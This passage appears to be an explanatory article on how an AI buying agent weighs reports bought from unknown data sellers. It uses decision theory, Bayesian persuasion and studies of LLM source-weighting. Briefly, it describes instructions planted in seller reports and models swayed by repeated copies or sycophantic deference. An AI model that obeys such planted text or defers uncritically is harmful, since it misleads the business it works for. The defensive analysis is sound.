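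An agent can also use the threshold to identify reports that aren't worth buying. To change its choice, the manufacturer needs a belief of 75%, or odds of 3. It starts at odds of 0.25, so the evidence must multiply its odds by 12. No single report can do that, whatever it contains, because even one from a seller known to be honest multiplies the odds by only 9. A single report therefore isn't worth even five cents. Two agreeing reports from independent sellers multiply the odds by 10.8, which raises the belief to 73%, just short of the threshold.

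### When free evidence can hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. This is because someone who looks at the evidence can still do what they would have done without it, so choosing the best action for each possible result can't be worse on average than choosing one action for all of them.

In the example, the manufacturer would choose A without any reports. If it buys three independent reports and switches to B only when all three give the lower rate, it gains about $103 on average. Switching gains it $1,000 in the 15.6% of cases where all three reports correctly give the lower rate, and loses it $3,000 in the 1.8% where all three are wrong.

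Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker has the right probabilities. Suppose one person controls the three sellers and the manufacturer doesn't know it. The manufacturer follows the same rule and still expects to gain $103, but the reports now agree on a false rate 16% of the time, so it loses about $325 on average and would have done better to buy nothing. Overestimating *h* has the same kind of effect.

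The theorem also assumes that reading the evidence changes only the reader's beliefs. An agent that has followed an instruction planted in a report can no longer choose to ignore the evidence. Even text without planted instructions can affect a model in this way. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can check a suggested answer, explicitly reject it and still let it determine the final answer. The same evidence helped models on problems they struggled with and hurt them on problems they could already solve.

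### A seller that chooses what to reveal

A seller can gain without lying, by controlling the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) models this with a sender who designs a test and commits to publishing the result, and a receiver who knows exactly how the test works and updates perfectly.

Suppose supplier B designs the test and wants the manufacturer's belief in the lower failure rate to reach 75%, the level needed to win the order, as often as possible. A perfectly accurate test would do this only 20% of the time, when the lower rate is true. B does better with a test that always passes parts with the lower rate and passes parts with the higher rate one time in twelve. A pass then raises the belief to exactly 75%. The parts pass 26.7% of the time, so B wins the order a third more often than it would with an accurate test.

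The manufacturer gains nothing on average from B's test, because the savings from good orders cancel the losses from bad ones. An accurate test would have been worth $200. Consistent with Good's theorem, the manufacturer is no worse off than with no test, but B has kept all the benefit by choosing the test.

A buyer can recover some of that benefit by demanding more certainty than it needs. If the manufacturer's software chooses B only when it is at least 90% certain, B's best test lets bad parts pass one time in thirty-six, and the manufacturer gains $133 on average. This works only if B believes that the manufacturer will keep to the stricter rule. If B can work out the real threshold from the agent's question, B has no reason to offer more than 75% certainty.

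An x402 seller has more freedom than the sender in this model. It can run several tests and sell only the most favourable one, without having to disclose the others. A buyer that assumes the published test was the only one will overestimate how much evidence a pass provides.

### Giving sources influence as they earn it

The formulas so far require a value for *h*. An alternative is to let each source change a decision only as much as its record justifies. Resnick and Sami introduced a method for doing this, the *influence limiter*, in 2007 and describe it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). They designed it for services that use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like.

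The limiter records how much each rater's rating changes the prediction for a user. Once the user rates the item, the limiter calculates whether that change made the prediction better or worse. It then scales down the rater's influence on the next item so that the most harm the rater could do never exceeds the good it has already done plus a small starting allowance.

If the operator wants *n* fake raters to do no more than *c* units of harm in total, each new rater's starting allowance is *c*/*n*. With a limit of one unit and a thousand possible fakes, each starts with a thousandth of a unit. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many raters are honest. A rater gains more influence only by making the predictions more accurate.

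An honest newcomer gets the same tiny allowance, so the limiter discards much of the newcomer's information. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(*n*/*c*). With *c* at one, protecting against a million fakes instead of a thousand only doubles this bound. They also prove that any method with the same protection must sometimes lose about as much, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from one who is guessing. If the number of fakes is unlimited, a safe system cannot use anyone's ratings.

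The limiter would suit an agent that buys daily price forecasts and soon learns which were right. It is harder to use for failure rates, because if the manufacturer orders from A, it may never learn B's true rate, and the seller's record doesn't change. The limiter also measures harm as prediction error, so a seller could gain influence on many trivial questions and use it on an important one. To prevent that, the manufacturer would have to weight each error by the money at stake. The guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, so an attacker might still use one rating to distort how the system interprets later ones.

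### Whether language models weigh sources correctly

An agent might not follow any of these rules unless its developer builds them in. Researchers have tested several parts of the problem, and the results depend heavily on the model.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on cases where two sources disagree. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Most of the stronger models could nearly always identify the better source. But when the researchers swapped the two records, the share of choices that switched with them ranged from 0% for Qwen3.8-27B to 100% for GPT-6 Sol, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 33% and GPT-5.4 at 6%. Siding with the better record is the sensible choice when all else is equal, so some models recognised which source was more reliable but barely used that fact when choosing.

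Adding a written rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of the records by 39 and 47 percentage points in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. The rule had almost no effect in a smaller one, so a developer can't assume it will work.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models update their answers as Bayes' theorem requires. It gave small Qwen and Gemma models multiple-choice questions, each with a suggested answer from a source of stated accuracy. By Bayes' theorem, raising that accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by 361, but it multiplied them by about 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. Both models still moved toward the suggestion when it came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". These models have only a few billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

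*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four larger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. The models adopted false answers more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher, which is the right direction of change. Answers that appeared to come from a lookup tool were especially influential. This is a concern for buyers because a stranger's report also arrives as tool output.

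A model that resists false claims isn't necessarily good at judging them. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it adopted suggestions from sources described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Instructions meant to make models defer less to users also made them less willing to accept well-supported corrections.

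### Copies, repetition and independence

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals, but that repeating information from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people. The claims were supported by one report or by three identical copies from different outlets. In another version, a note explained that all the copies came from one wire story. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

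| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note consistently. When the three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%, so part of the effect came from the different outlet names. A seller can create more names by opening more storefronts.

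All four models are old, and newer ones can do much better when they know how accurate reports are and how strongly reports from the same source depend on one another. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models this information with three reports from each of two sources. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies from one source nearly the weight of three independent reports, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to its starting belief.

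A simple instruction to count each source once greatly improved Haiku's answers when a source's reports were complete copies. When the reports were independent, the same instruction made Opus, Sol and Haiku less accurate, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. A more careful note, explaining that copies add nothing but separate reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm to any of the four models.

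A real buyer seldom knows how much its reports depend on one another, and software for detecting this has limits. Metales and colleagues tested a detector that compares wording. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the originals but none of the versions that three language models had rewritten. A second detector, which compares the names in the reports, caught most rewrites. When both detectors were used and phi4 was shown only one report from each group of copies, the share of false claims it accepted fell from about 60% to 14% for rewrites, but only to 34% when the rewrites included invented details. Neither detector could help when outlets colluded without copying one another, as storefronts with the same hidden controller could.

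The form of the evidence can also affect how far an agent changes its mind. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a summary, and measured how far 16 more tosses changed their estimates. Those changes implied that the models gave the full list the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, and the summary the weight of 9 to 151. When a model first wrote out the counts, it gave both forms a weight close to 64 tosses. A seller could therefore gain influence just by choosing whether to send a test log or a summary.

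General warnings may not help either. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI and Anthropic models judge reports from a person who told the truth 80% of the time, without giving the models that figure. Warning them that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often they treated a report as worthless. Irrelevant descriptions of the person also affected their judgments. One model discarded the report in 46% of sessions when the person was described as Black and 9% when described as white. When the researchers scored the models' trust against the truth over twelve rounds, the racial gap nearly disappeared for four of five models.

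These results are another reason to use the model that reads the reports only to extract each figure and the origin of each test, and to have ordinary software apply the formulas. Persuasive wording then can't increase a report's weight, although a false claim about a test's origin still could.

### What to do when nobody knows *h*

The factor of 3.3 depends on a guess, because the manufacturer has no way of knowing whether a stranger is 80% likely to be honest. Ratings based on the buyer's own payments and spot checks can inform that guess, but a large enough bribe from B could still bring *h* for this purchase close to zero. The factor would then be close to 1, and the report should change almost nothing.

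The manufacturer can still reach a decision without an exact value. It needs to know only whether *h* is high enough for the combined factor to reach 12. If every seller is independent and *a* is 0.9, these are the lowest values that work:

| Independent sellers giving the lower rate | Lowest *h* that justifies choosing B |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 55% |

The same method works for doubts about whether the reports are independent. With three agreeing reports and *h* at 0.8, the manufacturer should choose B only if it thinks there is less than about a 24% chance that one party secretly controls all three sources. It could hardly be that confident when the wallets all appeared last month.

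Sometimes the bounds on *h* are too wide to settle the choice. If *h* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, three independent reports justify a belief anywhere from 56% to 96%, a range that includes the threshold. A cautious manufacturer would use the lower figure and stay with A. It would give up little, because even perfect knowledge of B's failure rate would be worth only $200 on average, a 20% chance of saving $1,000. A $2,000 laboratory test would cost far more than it is worth for this order, though it could pay off if the manufacturer buys the same part every month.

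The agent can also learn about *h* by finding out whether the report was true, but it learns much more from a false report than from a true one. If the lower rate proves false, the probability that the seller was honest falls from 80% to 29%. If it proves true, the probability barely changes, because a dishonest seller would have given the same figure. It falls slightly, to 78%, because an honest seller might have given a different figure by mistake. A long run of correct reports that all favour the same supplier is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

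### A procedure for the failure-rate report

For this order, the manufacturer's agent could proceed as follows:

1. Record the choice it would make without any reports, which is A, and what would change it. Here it would need to be 75% sure of B's lower rate, and it starts at 20%.
2. Check whether the reports it could buy might provide the missing factor of 12. If they couldn't even with favourable assumptions, it should buy nothing and order from A.
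3. Look for at least three sellers with different owners and different test data, preferably ones it has dealt with before and that have no link to B. If it can't find them, it should also order from A.
4. Send each seller the same neutral question about many suppliers, without mentioning the quotes or a preference. It should wait for all the answers before comparing them.
5. Extract only the failure rates, part numbers, test dates and sources of the tests. Software should discard the rest before the model that makes the decision sees it.
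6. Cross-check the origins. Reports that share a test, an owner or a source of funds shouldn't count as independent. The agent should also compare the sellers' figures for A with the 1% that the manufacturer knows from its own orders.
7. Calculate the belief using the lowest plausible *h* and a realistic chance of common control. If one of three independent sellers gives the higher rate, the belief is only about 23% even when *h* is 0.8, and the agent should stay with A.
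8. Choose B only if the cautious figure is above 75%. Otherwise it should ignore the reports completely, including any suggestion in them about where to buy a better one.
9. Keep a record of each seller's figure. If the manufacturer does order from B, it should compare the figure with the parts that actually fail and use the result the next time it considers that seller.
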